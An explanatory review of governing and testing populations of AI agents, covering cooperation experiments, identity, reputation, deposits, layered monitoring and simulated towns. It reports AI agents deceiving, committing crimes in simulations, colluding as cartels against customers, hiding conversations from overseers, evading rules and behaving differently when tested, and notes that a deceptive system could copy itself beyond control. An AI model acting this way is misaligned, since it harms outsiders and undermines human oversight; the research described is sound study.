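Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too. People have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that deceives people could also gain the means to copy itself without their control. The simulated market for calculations shows a simpler problem, in which people choose by price and lose a quality they did not measure.

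The effects of competition can differ greatly depending on who chooses which agents reproduce. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents could fight and reproduce. Attacks disappeared in a version where every agent survived but had to attract a mate to reproduce.

Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. This would prevent uncontrolled selection but, like a central halt, would concentrate power. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, instead want regulators to measure a system's capacity to evolve before they impose such controls.

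### When cooperation pays

Agents often gain something in return for cooperating with each other, but the pessimistic models assume that restraint only puts an agent at a disadvantage. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When the models played only once, all except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always betrayed the other player.

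Repeating the game changes the incentives. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who each cooperate until the other betrays them can expect 10 points each. A player who betrays such a partner in the first round gets 3 points, then 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7.

The researchers also tried a mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do. They then simulated users who gradually switched to better-performing models. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone betrays, and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

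| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection thus removed what little cooperation there was in single games but strengthened it where cooperating was to a player's advantage. Reputation, which matters most among strangers on a marketplace, worked poorly. Players who changed partners each round and saw their new partner's record scored only 0.23 to 0.32, and Tewolde and colleagues did not simulate selection in that case. Selection changed only the mix of six existing models, so no new variant could arise to exploit the cooperators. Universal betrayal remains a stable outcome under all these arrangements, so a population that starts out that way may not change.

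*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) allowed new strategies to arise. Agents could give resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. After each generation, the best-performing half survived and advised the new agents. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that these changes might come from a bias in how models write new strategies rather than from selection.

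Later results also conflict. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a tendency to cooperate survived selection in populations of 12. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), where simulated users copied successful assistants, newer models led to worse results for the group.

Everyone affected in these games is also a player, so players who cooperate can benefit in return. But in the farming economy, people give the farms nothing in return for beer, and a child who breathes delivery vehicles' fumes is in the same position. Sellers in a cartel can also cooperate well with each other at their customers' expense. Competition may therefore preserve cooperation among agents while eroding their restraint towards outsiders, unless someone rewards that restraint.

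## Rules and infrastructure meant to secure these properties

To reward restraint, people need to know which agent did what and who owns it. They also need a way to make the owner pay for harm and someone to settle disputes. Each of the main tools for this protects some of the four properties but can damage others.

| Tool | What it protects | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Responsiveness: victims can find the owner | Resistance to domination: the keeper of the register can shut anyone out |
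| Reputation | Resilience: agents avoid known cheats | Pluralism: newcomers struggle to win work |
| Enforceable commitments | Resilience: agents can cooperate without trusting each other | Responsiveness: cartels can use them too, and mistakes are hard to undo |
| Limits on speed and simultaneous action | Resilience: people have time to stop a cascade | Resistance to domination: whoever sets the limits can hold back rivals |
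| Interoperability | Pluralism and resistance to domination: users can switch providers | Resilience: faults and attacks can reach more agents |
| Ways to appeal | Responsiveness and resistance to domination: victims can get decisions reversed | Resilience: urgent measures take longer |

Experimenters have tested reputation and commitments in small games. The larger designs that combine these tools, from ARIA, Google DeepMind and a project called AgentCity, are still proposals.

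### Identity

Suppose a seller's agent on the bicycle marketplace takes a payment and sends nothing. The operator can expel the agent, but the seller loses little if it can open a new account within a minute. The central directory that Tomašev and colleagues propose would prevent this. Each agent would sign its messages with a secret key, anyone could check the signature against the directory, and the directory entry would link the agent to its legal owner. Any agent it created would be registered to the same owner.

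*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a way to identify agents without a central directory. Owners control their agents' identifiers and can move them between platforms. A marketplace might sign a certificate stating that a seller has completed 500 sales, and the seller could then show it to buyers elsewhere. A buyer's agent has to trust the marketplace that signed the certificate, but can check the certificate without the marketplace's permission. Sellers would have less to fear from expulsion because they could take their record with them. The marketplace could still refuse to issue certificates, and regulators might be able to revoke them.

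Neither version stops one person from registering 60 agents. Where this matters, as in a vote or a handout, the paper suggests proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. Some systems rely on verified people to vouch for a newcomer, which could exclude people with few contacts. Others scan the newcomer's iris, and so depend on whoever makes the scanner.

Identifying agents also reduces their owners' privacy, since whoever keeps a permanent record of signed actions would see what every owner buys and sells. Identification shows who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent will behave well. Even safety certificates for every agent would miss some risks, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), because agents can combine their abilities in ways that checks on individual agents don't cover.

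### Reputation

Once agents have lasting identities, others can keep score. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose to update an agent's reputation $\rho$ after each task with a formula that gives older tasks less and less weight:

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\rho_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,S$$

Here $S$ is the agent's score on the latest task, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly reputation changes. Every agent starts at 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, ten perfect tasks raise an agent's reputation to 0.83. If the agent then cheats and scores 0, its reputation falls only to 0.74, and four more perfect tasks bring it back to 0.83. The formula doesn't include a task's value, so an agent could do ten £5 jobs honestly and then cheat on a £500 one. A smaller $\lambda$ would increase the penalty for cheating, but an honest mistake with the same score would be penalised just as much.

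An agent whose reputation falls below 0.5 would do better to start again under a new name, so the system works only if identity checks prevent this. Newcomers are also at a disadvantage against established agents. In AgentCity, agents bid for tasks, and by default quality (reputation multiplied by suitability) counts for 60% of a bid's score and price for 40%. To beat the agent with a reputation of 0.83, an equally suitable newcomer would have to bid lower by about half the task's budget.

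### Deposits and automatic contracts

Reputation punishes a broken promise later, if at all. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to pay a deposit before they take on high-stakes tasks and to lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. If a cheat gains $g$ and has a chance $p$ of getting caught, the deposit $d$ deters it only when

$$p\,d > g$$

To deter a seller that could gain £200 by cheating, the deposit must exceed £400 if the overseer catches half of all cheats, and £2,000 if it catches a tenth. Poor detection therefore requires deposits that a large company can easily afford but that would shut out someone selling a single bicycle.

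A smart contract is a program that holds a payment and releases it when set conditions are met. It can check whether a tracking record shows a delivery, but not whether the bicycle is in good condition. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using AI judges for such questions, but admit that the judges would need protection from manipulation. A judge that runs on the same model as the seller's agent may also make the same mistakes as that agent. Automatic payment also removes the chance to reconsider. When the courier firm's new format led an agent to record undelivered bicycles as delivered, a smart contract would have immediately paid for all of them.

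### What works in experiments

CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts, also reports how each model performed. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before it answered. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points and ran each combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

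There were three games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one point into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

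Mediators and contracts can change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the victim gets 0. A mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to betray on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than betraying, and it is better when the other player also delegates. A contract could instead require a lone betrayer to pay the victim 2, leaving the betrayer with 1 and the victim with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

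Each model designed and proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players voted on which proposal to apply. One good proposal was often enough. In theory, all four kinds of mechanism can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences between the mechanisms' results come from how the models played. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

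The gains were also uneven. The table shows each model's average payoff across all four games before selection, on a scale from 0 (everyone betrays) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Model | Repetition | Mediator | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
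| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

With contracts, the Gemini models scored higher than they would under full cooperation, which is possible because contracts move points from one player to another. Claude scored lower with contracts than with mediators, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Its result with contracts is uncertain (0.56 ± 0.29), but the pattern resembles Project Deal in that a tool can make the group better off while some users still do worse than others because of the agent they have.

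Reputation failed in an unexpected way when players met a new partner each round, as they punished betrayal but did not reward good behaviour. They betrayed 80% to 100% of partners that had just betrayed someone, but cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In another version, players also saw whom their partner had faced and how those players had behaved before. This should have helped them tell justified punishment from unprovoked betrayal, but the average payoff fell. Shorter records worked better than longer ones, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make better use of a record.

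Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion. A contract that fines any seller for undercutting the others would hold a cartel together more reliably than the fear of a price war.

### Limits on speed and simultaneous action

Tomašev and colleagues want automatic brakes that respond in stages. If trading suddenly speeds up, or one group of agents takes over a resource, the system would first charge higher fees or limit how often those agents can act. Only after a severe disturbance would it pause all non-essential activity until analysts had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

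They also suggest a tiny charge for every interaction. At a tenth of a penny, a buyer's agent that sends 200 messages would pay 20p, while the agents that sent 2.4 million requests to Anthropic's job queue would have paid £2,400. A charge on adding repetitive material to a shared database would work similarly. But as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, repetition can be useful. If five agents independently check a claim and reach the same conclusion, their reports look redundant, and a charge would discourage the checks that give people reason to trust the claim.

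Agents can learn to stay just below any fixed limit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the limits to be secret and to change over time, as in a financial audit. But a seller halted under a secret limit cannot tell whether the operator applied it fairly, so secrecy weakens the protection against domination that public rules offer. One compromise would be to keep the limits secret but let an independent body inspect them and review each halt.

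Speed limits could also protect people with weaker agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that agents will negotiate ever faster, as trading programs do, which will benefit users with the most computing power. But making agents act at different times can do more to prevent simultaneous action than slowing them all down equally, as Kohli's market simulation showed with varied selling thresholds.

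### Interoperability and appeals

Agents from different companies need common protocols to work together. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools and data. If a seller's agent can work on any marketplace, an operator has less power over the seller when it threatens to expel the agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds that protocols are not enough without reliable ways to identify and bill agents.

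More connections also give faults more ways to spread. In the simple contagion model, if an agent has a 10% chance of passing a fault to each contact, the fault dies out when agents have eight contacts each but spreads when they have twelve. A flaw in the protocol itself could affect every agent that uses it, whichever company built the agent.

All these tools will sometimes penalise the wrong agent. A useful appeal therefore needs a record of what happened and a reviewer who did not make the original decision and can reverse it quickly. Tomašev and colleagues propose standard logs of agents' inputs and actions so that investigators can trace harm to its cause. For harm that many agents caused together, they point to company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity so that victims need not identify the employee at fault.

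The number of appeals could be the bigger problem. Suppose software checks a million payments a day and wrongly freezes one in a thousand. If all the victims appeal and each reviewer can handle 20 cases a day, the operator needs 50 reviewers. With fewer, the backlog grows every day and the right to appeal becomes mostly nominal.

### ARIA's contracts without a platform

In ARIA's plan for contracts without an intermediary, an agent works out its user's security requirements, negotiates a common policy with the other agent, finds or designs a technical procedure that enforces it, and reports back in a form the user can check.

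For example, someone who applies for a loan today has to trust the lender to delete their financial records afterwards. ARIA wants the borrower's and lender's agents to agree exactly what the lender may keep and for how long, and to produce proof that the lender has kept to the agreement. This could rely on cryptography for computing with encrypted data or proving that a computation followed agreed rules, but such methods are still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware, which shields a program and its data from outside interference, is already practical but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA would use the hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography for more important deals that can tolerate the slower speed.

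If this works, no operator can dominate agents by controlling the place where they meet. But the loan applicant now depends on whoever makes the secure chips and maintains the software, and if most agents use the same chips, a single flaw exposes them all. Privacy can also hide wrongdoing. ARIA lists hiding the true nature of a conversation from overseers among agents' special abilities, and cartels against humans as a risk of teaching agents cryptography. If two sellers' agents privately agreed to keep prices high, buyers would have little evidence for a complaint.

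ARIA's document, last updated in February 2026, sets out a plan and reports no results. The agency intends to test the tools in an open competition called the Arena.

### DeepMind's controlled markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* and the later paper by Tomašev and colleagues accept more central control. The earlier paper proposes "sandbox economies", markets in which agents trade with one another behind a partial barrier. The barrier is partial because a completely sealed market would be useless to people, and a completely open one could spread a crash to the human economy. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with supervised exchange into ordinary money.

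A separate currency would also allow every user to have the same budget. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction in which people with equal means bid for resources. Suppose Anna and Ben each get 100 credits. Anna's agent pays 60 for a hotel room by the beach, and Ben's pays 30 for one near the station, leaving Anna with 40 credits and Ben with 70. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would prefer the other's room and remaining credits.

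The paper acknowledges that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need other protection. Equal budgets would also achieve little if rich users could buy more credits. The paper cites early studies in which auctions with self-contained credits produced good results, provided that agents considered the future, but it does not test the whole scheme.

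Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation with liability and insurance. They expect each layer to miss some problems, and they rely on the other layers to catch them. If each of the four misses 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through. The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. Suppose the agents, the AI judges and the monitoring software all run on the same model, and 5% of attacks fool that model wherever it is used. At least 5% of attacks could then pass every layer that relies on the model. Unless outside regulation stopped them, that would be 500 times as many as in the independent case. Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers' failures must be largely uncorrelated. They report no tests and describe many of the measures as not yet fully developed.

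### AgentCity's separation of powers

Ruan and Zhang want to prevent a population of agents from planning, carrying out and judging its own work without people being able to see what it does. In their design, agents make rules, software carries them out, and people judge the results.

A proposal to divide up a large task needs at least five sponsors. The agents discuss it, and at least 60% of them must vote. Each voter ranks all the options, and the option that wins the most one-to-one comparisons is adopted. Software checks the result against a human-written constitution, turns it into a smart contract and publishes it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Agents then bid for the work. If software detects suspicious behaviour by an agent, it freezes the agent and refers the case to a panel of at least five people, who can punish the agent's owner.

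The powers are less separate than they look. The human panel can also amend the constitution, so the same branch judges cases and changes the highest rules. The people who fund the economy define its purpose, while agents decide only how to carry out the work. People who neither fund the economy nor own an agent in it have no vote.

Each agent has one vote, so an owner who can afford deposits for 60 agents gets 60 votes. Software tries to detect such blocs by looking for agents with unusually similar rankings. But agents that run on the same model may rank options alike without coordinating, and a real bloc could evade detection by agreeing only on its first choice and ranking the rest at random. The default limit on concentration is also generous, letting one agent take about 63% of the work.

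Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough panel members would cost 67% to 80% of the project's value, and call this irrational. Bribery would still be profitable for someone who could take the project's whole value. The design also relies on four types of "clerk" agent, which register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang assume that nobody corrupts them. They acknowledge that the system has no defence if the panel is corrupt and most agents are hostile.

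The April 2026 version reports only pilot runs with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the planned experiment was feasible. That experiment would compare four levels of governance, each in ten runs with 200 agents. Halfway through, the experimenters would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and declare one finished project defective. Fixed rules would replace the human judges, so even a successful result would not show whether real judges could resist bribery or pressure.

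### One authority or several

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people live in constant distrust unless a common power enforces order, and that they should give up some freedom to a sovereign who can do so. Bariach and Law think AI agents face a similar "state of nature", in which an agent has little assurance about what others will do, even if its own intentions are good.

The best argument for a single authority is that somebody must make the final decision. Suppose one marketplace bans an agent for fraud, but another earns fees from it and lets it stay. The fraud continues unless someone has authority over both marketplaces. If a court has that authority, it is the final authority that Hobbes had in mind. A single authority could also have paused every market at once during the Flash Crash, and people who suffer harm would at least know whom to blame.

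Baronchelli rejects Hobbes's solution of a single authority and prefers an arrangement like that of financial markets, where different institutions hold different powers. The strongest reason to prefer it is that nobody should judge their own case. An exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate the exchange, and a court can overrule the regulator. A trader who thinks the exchange acted unfairly can therefore complain to someone who did not make the decision, whereas a single authority would judge every complaint against itself. Hobbes was right that disputes need a final decision, but different bodies can make that decision for different kinds of dispute.

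Dividing power does not remove the risk of capture. To be much use against domination, a register must be able to exclude even the largest company from the market, and that power lets it exclude anyone. Tomašev and colleagues accept that powerful people or a group of agents could capture their own enforcement system and use it against others. Decentralised technology moves this risk to the people who maintain the protocol and decide on its updates.

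How power over a register is divided greatly affects how easily a company can abuse it. Suppose three bodies oversee a register, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of a dominant company. The table shows the probability that the company can expel a rival unfairly and the probability that it can prevent its own agents from being expelled.

| Who can expel an agent | Company can expel a rival | Company can protect itself |
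|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A majority rule protects best against both dangers. But if all three bodies depend on the same source of money, they may fail together, in which case every figure in the table returns to 10%.

The number of bodies that must approve an action should depend on how urgent it is and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. A wrongful one-hour pause does limited damage, and a cascade needs a fast response, so any one body could have the power to order such a pause. A second body should have to approve an extension, or the first could keep renewing the pause. Expulsion does lasting harm and is rarely as urgent, so two bodies should have to approve it from the start.

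Users also have some protection if they can move to a rival register whose certificates other agents accept. But a fraudster rightly expelled from the first register could also move to the rival. If the rival has to honour the first register's expulsions, a company that captures the first register can shut its competitors out of both.

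## Testing ecosystems in simulations and test environments

The argument for expelling agents by majority rule, like most arguments about rules for agents, depends on assumed probabilities. To find out how a rule works with actual agents, researchers have to run a population with and without it and compare the results.

Experimenters test an ecosystem by setting up a whole population of agents and changing something, such as a rule or the honesty of a few agents, rather than by setting a single model a task and scoring its answer. Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains.

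### Why 1,000 agents are not 1,000 observations

Agents in the same run influence each other, so their choices are not independent. When 1,000 GPT-4o agents with four contacts each played the naming game, they settled on "he" in 71% of runs and on "she" in the others. A researcher who ran the game once would see almost all 1,000 agents use the same word, but there would be a 29% chance that the word was "she". With five runs, there would still be a 15% chance that most of them settled on "she". Passaro and colleagues ran each condition of this size 1,000 times, which reduces the margin of error to about 3 percentage points. They also used 200 different networks of each type, in case a single random network was unusual.

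Estimating the risk of rare disasters also takes many runs. If none of five runs ends in collapse, the true chance of collapse in each run could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five runs would end without one 5% of the time. It takes about 100 runs without a collapse to lower this limit to 3%.

Few experiments with live models come close to these numbers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied a simulated town in which ten agents based on the model Grok can work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. In three runs with identical rules, one town had 33 crimes and the other two had four between them. The researchers completed 79 runs, but only three to five per condition, so they did no significance tests.

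Every town also had the same ten characters, a problem that more runs would not have solved. In the second of the four studies, one character, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes. The 79 runs with the same cast are much weaker evidence of how such populations behave in general than 79 runs with different casts would be.

### A test procedure

Suppose a marketplace wants to know whether it should demand proof of delivery before it pays sellers. It could test the rule in seven steps:

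1. State the function to protect, and what counts as failure, before the first run. The marketplace might require that 95% of paid-for bicycles arrive within a week. Different functions need separate measures. Hyland-Wood and colleagues called a town stable only if at least half the agents survived, agents voted on the last day and crime stayed within a limit. One town without a single crime failed because most of its agents ran out of energy and died.
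2. Map who interacts with whom. Payments, ratings and messages need separate maps, since a hub for one may be unimportant for another. To check how much fixed contacts matter, Passaro and colleagues also ran a version that reshuffled all contacts before every interaction but left each agent with the same number.
3. Choose baselines. The marketplace needs runs without any disturbance, runs with the disturbance but without the new rule, and runs in which agents cannot affect each other. In one baseline for the simulated town, a signed log recorded every action but nobody enforced any rules. Those towns were no more stable than towns without a log.
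4. Vary one factor at a time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared punishment based on witnesses with punishment based on a complete record. There were 154 crimes with witnesses and 118 with the record. But the experimenters had also told the second group that every reported crime would be proven, so the announcement alone could explain the difference.
5. Inject faults or hostile agents. Their number and position should vary, with some at hubs and some at random.
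6. Measure the loss and the recovery, and keep watching for long enough. In one of the studies, eight punishments were not followed by another crime by the same agent. Seven of them came in the last two hours of a 48-hour run, so those agents had little time to offend again.
7. Repeat the test with other models, and with mixtures of models.

Faults can also lie in the infrastructure. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform that blocked crimes and judged complaints. No crimes took place while this host was honest. The experimenters then had the host let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports about other organisations' agents. Over five runs there were 71 crimes. None of the 42 complaints about them succeeded, while all 55 false reports got an innocent agent punished.

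The same cheating had no effect when each organisation checked the others' actions for itself. This follows from the design, because an action needed the other organisations' approval and the agents had no way to attack the checks. The researchers had also developed the checking system themselves. The agents' reactions are more informative because the design did not determine them. Complaints from the two honest organisations rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, and nobody proposed to remove an agent of the cheating organisation. The researchers had expected victims to stop complaining or to strike back.

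### What a testbed needs

A testbed is a contained environment in which researchers can run, disturb and measure a population of agents. The call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences sets five requirements:

- Scale: a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- Fidelity: agents that behave like the most capable current ones, not like crude abstractions.
- External validity: a principled account of the conditions in which the results should and should not be trusted.
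- Safety: researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it escape.
- Reproducibility: other researchers can compare different methods.

Lee and colleagues add that researchers should be able to isolate causes by adjusting features such as the range of permitted actions or the frequency of audits. Agents can make this harder by learning to get around the rules. For example, a turn-taking rule may work in a small group but break down in a large one, where agents learn to flood the channel. An experiment on the effect of population size would then partly measure how well agents evade the rule.

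#### Scale against fidelity

The first two requirements conflict because capable models are expensive to run. Suppose 10,000 agents play the naming game for 50 rounds, with 10,000 interactions per round. Each interaction takes two model calls, so one run takes a million calls and 1,000 runs take a billion.

Flint and colleagues avoided this by recording each model's choice probabilities in advance. They described every possible memory to the model and read off the probabilities it gave to the next word. If the model gave "her" 30%, "his" 20% and other words the rest, a simulated agent with that memory would choose "her" 60% of the time.

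With the same figures, one can calculate what would happen in an infinitely large population. Let $s_m$ be the share of agents with memory $m$, and $T_{ab}^{m}$ the probability that an agent with memory $a$ has memory $m$ after it meets an agent with memory $b$. The share $s_m$ then changes at the rate

$$\sum_{a,b} s_a\,s_b\,T_{ab}^{m} \;-\; s_m$$

The sum represents the agents that have memory $m$ after their latest interaction, and the subtracted term represents those that had it before. The population has settled when the two are equal for every memory.

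The method works only when agents can be in few situations. If agents choose among $W$ words and remember up to $H$ interactions, including both players' choices, the number of possible memories is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H} W^{2h}$$

With five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories for two words, which is manageable, but about 10 billion for ten words. For agents that haggle in ordinary language, nobody could list all the possible situations.

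Another approach, suggested by Schmidt Sciences, is to replace the most capable models with smaller ones trained to imitate them. Researchers could check the imitation by comparing small populations of both. This check might not be enough, because in a large population, slight preferences can make an outcome certain. An error too small to notice among 20 agents could change the result among 10,000.

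### Concordia

Concordia is an open-source library for simulating agents that act through ordinary language. It borrows the idea of a game master from tabletop role-playing games, as Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues explain in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025). Agents say what they want to do, and the game master decides what happens. The game master can combine a language model with code, so a researcher could have the model describe a conversation and use code to track money. Agents consist of exchangeable parts, such as memory and planning, which makes it easier to vary one factor at a time.

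Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish between using the library to compare AI systems and using it to model the real world. A fair comparison needs balanced scenarios and clear scores, while a realistic model has to let events follow from its starting conditions, whatever the outcome. An agent's score in a balanced contest is therefore a poor forecast of how a market would develop.

The best-known use of Concordia is a 2024 contest that tested how well agents cooperate with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results for 25 teams. The scenarios included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent made up most of the population, which showed whether its cooperation could survive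 a selfish minority. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' customs.

The final scenarios were new to the teams. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), and only five agents clearly outperformed the baseline agent. Some participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned their agents to those. All agents ran on one small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Dividing agents into residents and visitors is still useful, for example to test whether a new shopping agent works only when most other agents are copies of it.

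### Emergence World

Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town is a reconstruction of a larger one. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the original in *Emergence World*. It has more than 40 places, over 120 tools and live weather and news. Ten agents live there continuously, keep diaries, and can change their constitution by vote. The researchers started five towns with the same rules and characters but different models, and watched them for 15 days.

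| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes as a share of actions | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| All four mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 12 |

The town without crime had the most verified deception, mostly by agents that begged for credits while they still had some. Crime also does not explain which towns died out. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived, while Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the logs that the Grok agents probably died from lack of energy. A single safety score would have hidden these differences, whereas Akkil and colleagues track eleven indicators, including survival, voting, inequality and the range of relationships.

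In the mixed town, only 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions were crimes. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained these agents. That is possible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, so the difference could also come from the characters they played. Akkil and colleagues saw the same broad pattern across several runs of each set-up, but they give figures from only one run per town, as illustrations.

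The platform can also simulate phishing, sudden scarcity, failing infrastructure or a rogue agent. These features would suit tests of resilience, but the published comparison changed only the models. Other researchers can't easily repeat the comparison, because the software that runs the town is not public, though the prompts and logs are, and the developer of the Grok model has retired it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked for the software in October 2026, received no answer before they finished their paper, and built their own version with a newer Grok model.

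### ARIA's Arena

ARIA is planning the Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. There will be several million pounds in prizes. ARIA has published an initial specification and expects to open the site in early 2027.

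The Arena's paid attackers and real goods could reveal weaknesses that a simulation's designers did not think of. It will probably be less suited to measuring how much a particular rule helps, because teams, attackers and strategies will all change from one event to the next. Researchers could make good use of it by looking for new failures there and then reproducing them in a simulation that they can run hundreds of times.

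### Adversarial tests of institutions

An adversarial test can also target an institution, such as a vote, peer review or a reputation system. Some agents try to make it fail, and the researcher measures whether it still works regardless of who takes part. In a test of peer review, hostile agents might submit papers with invented references and praise each other's work, while the researcher measures the share of false conclusions that are accepted.

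This kind of test is still at an early stage. In one preliminary experiment, ten agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds under direct, representative or "liquid" democracy, in which voters can delegate their votes. The experimenters told up to 90% of the agents to reduce the group's resources while appearing reasonable. Decision-making broke down only when the share of hostile agents was very high, but this is weak evidence that democracy made the group resilient, because the hostile agents kept reverting to cooperation. Before testing an institution, researchers should measure how much damage hostile agents do without any institution to restrain them.

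### How simulations mislead

Small details of a prompt can decide the result. Anchor's description included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" through "physical confrontations", which largely explains its crimes. But when Anchor ran on Gemini in the original mixed town, it committed only 3 of 237 crimes. The reconstructed town also rewarded crime more, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. To separate these influences, researchers would need to run several versions of each description on several models.

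Results also depend on the settings experimenters choose. Hyland-Wood and colleagues raised the reward for crime in pilot runs until a town without enforcement had at least ten crimes a day. They recorded this choice in advance, and the rules they tested can still be compared with each other. But the number of crimes in their baseline does not show how often agents would commit crimes elsewhere.

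Models may also recognise that they are being tested. They might then behave better than usual because they expect to be judged, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't count the crimes as a failure of the model, since the crimes were moves in a game. If all agents run on the same model, they may all recognise the test at once, so adding more agents would not average out the error. Researchers can vary how artificial the setting looks and compare the agents' behaviour with records of real use.

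Agents might also imitate human history. Language models learn from many accounts of strikes, bank runs and wars, so a simulated strike may reflect these accounts rather than the agents' incentives. Researchers can check for this by changing the incentives so that the historical behavior no longer makes sense, for example by making it impossible for a strike to raise wages. If the agents still strike, they are probably imitating the accounts.

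We also can't assume that agents always behave like people. Research on crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In the simulated town, agents typically committed their next crime within an hour of being punished, even when a complete record proved almost every report. But Anchor received nearly all these punishments, so agents with other instructions might have responded differently.

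### Auditing a metric: the Contagion Tensor

A metric can also pick up an effect that the simulation itself created. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) proposes a measure of how strongly agents' outputs affect each other and shows how easily such a measure can mislead.

The measure starts with how unevenly an agent spreads its answers over a set of categories. An agent that uses all categories equally scores 0. For other agents, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the measure of herding in the song experiment but treats the two distributions symmetrically. The "tensor" is a table of these scores for each type of input, agent and point in time. Liu averages them and calculates a ratio:

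$$\text{CAF} = \frac{\text{average score in the tested condition}}{\text{average score in the baseline}}$$

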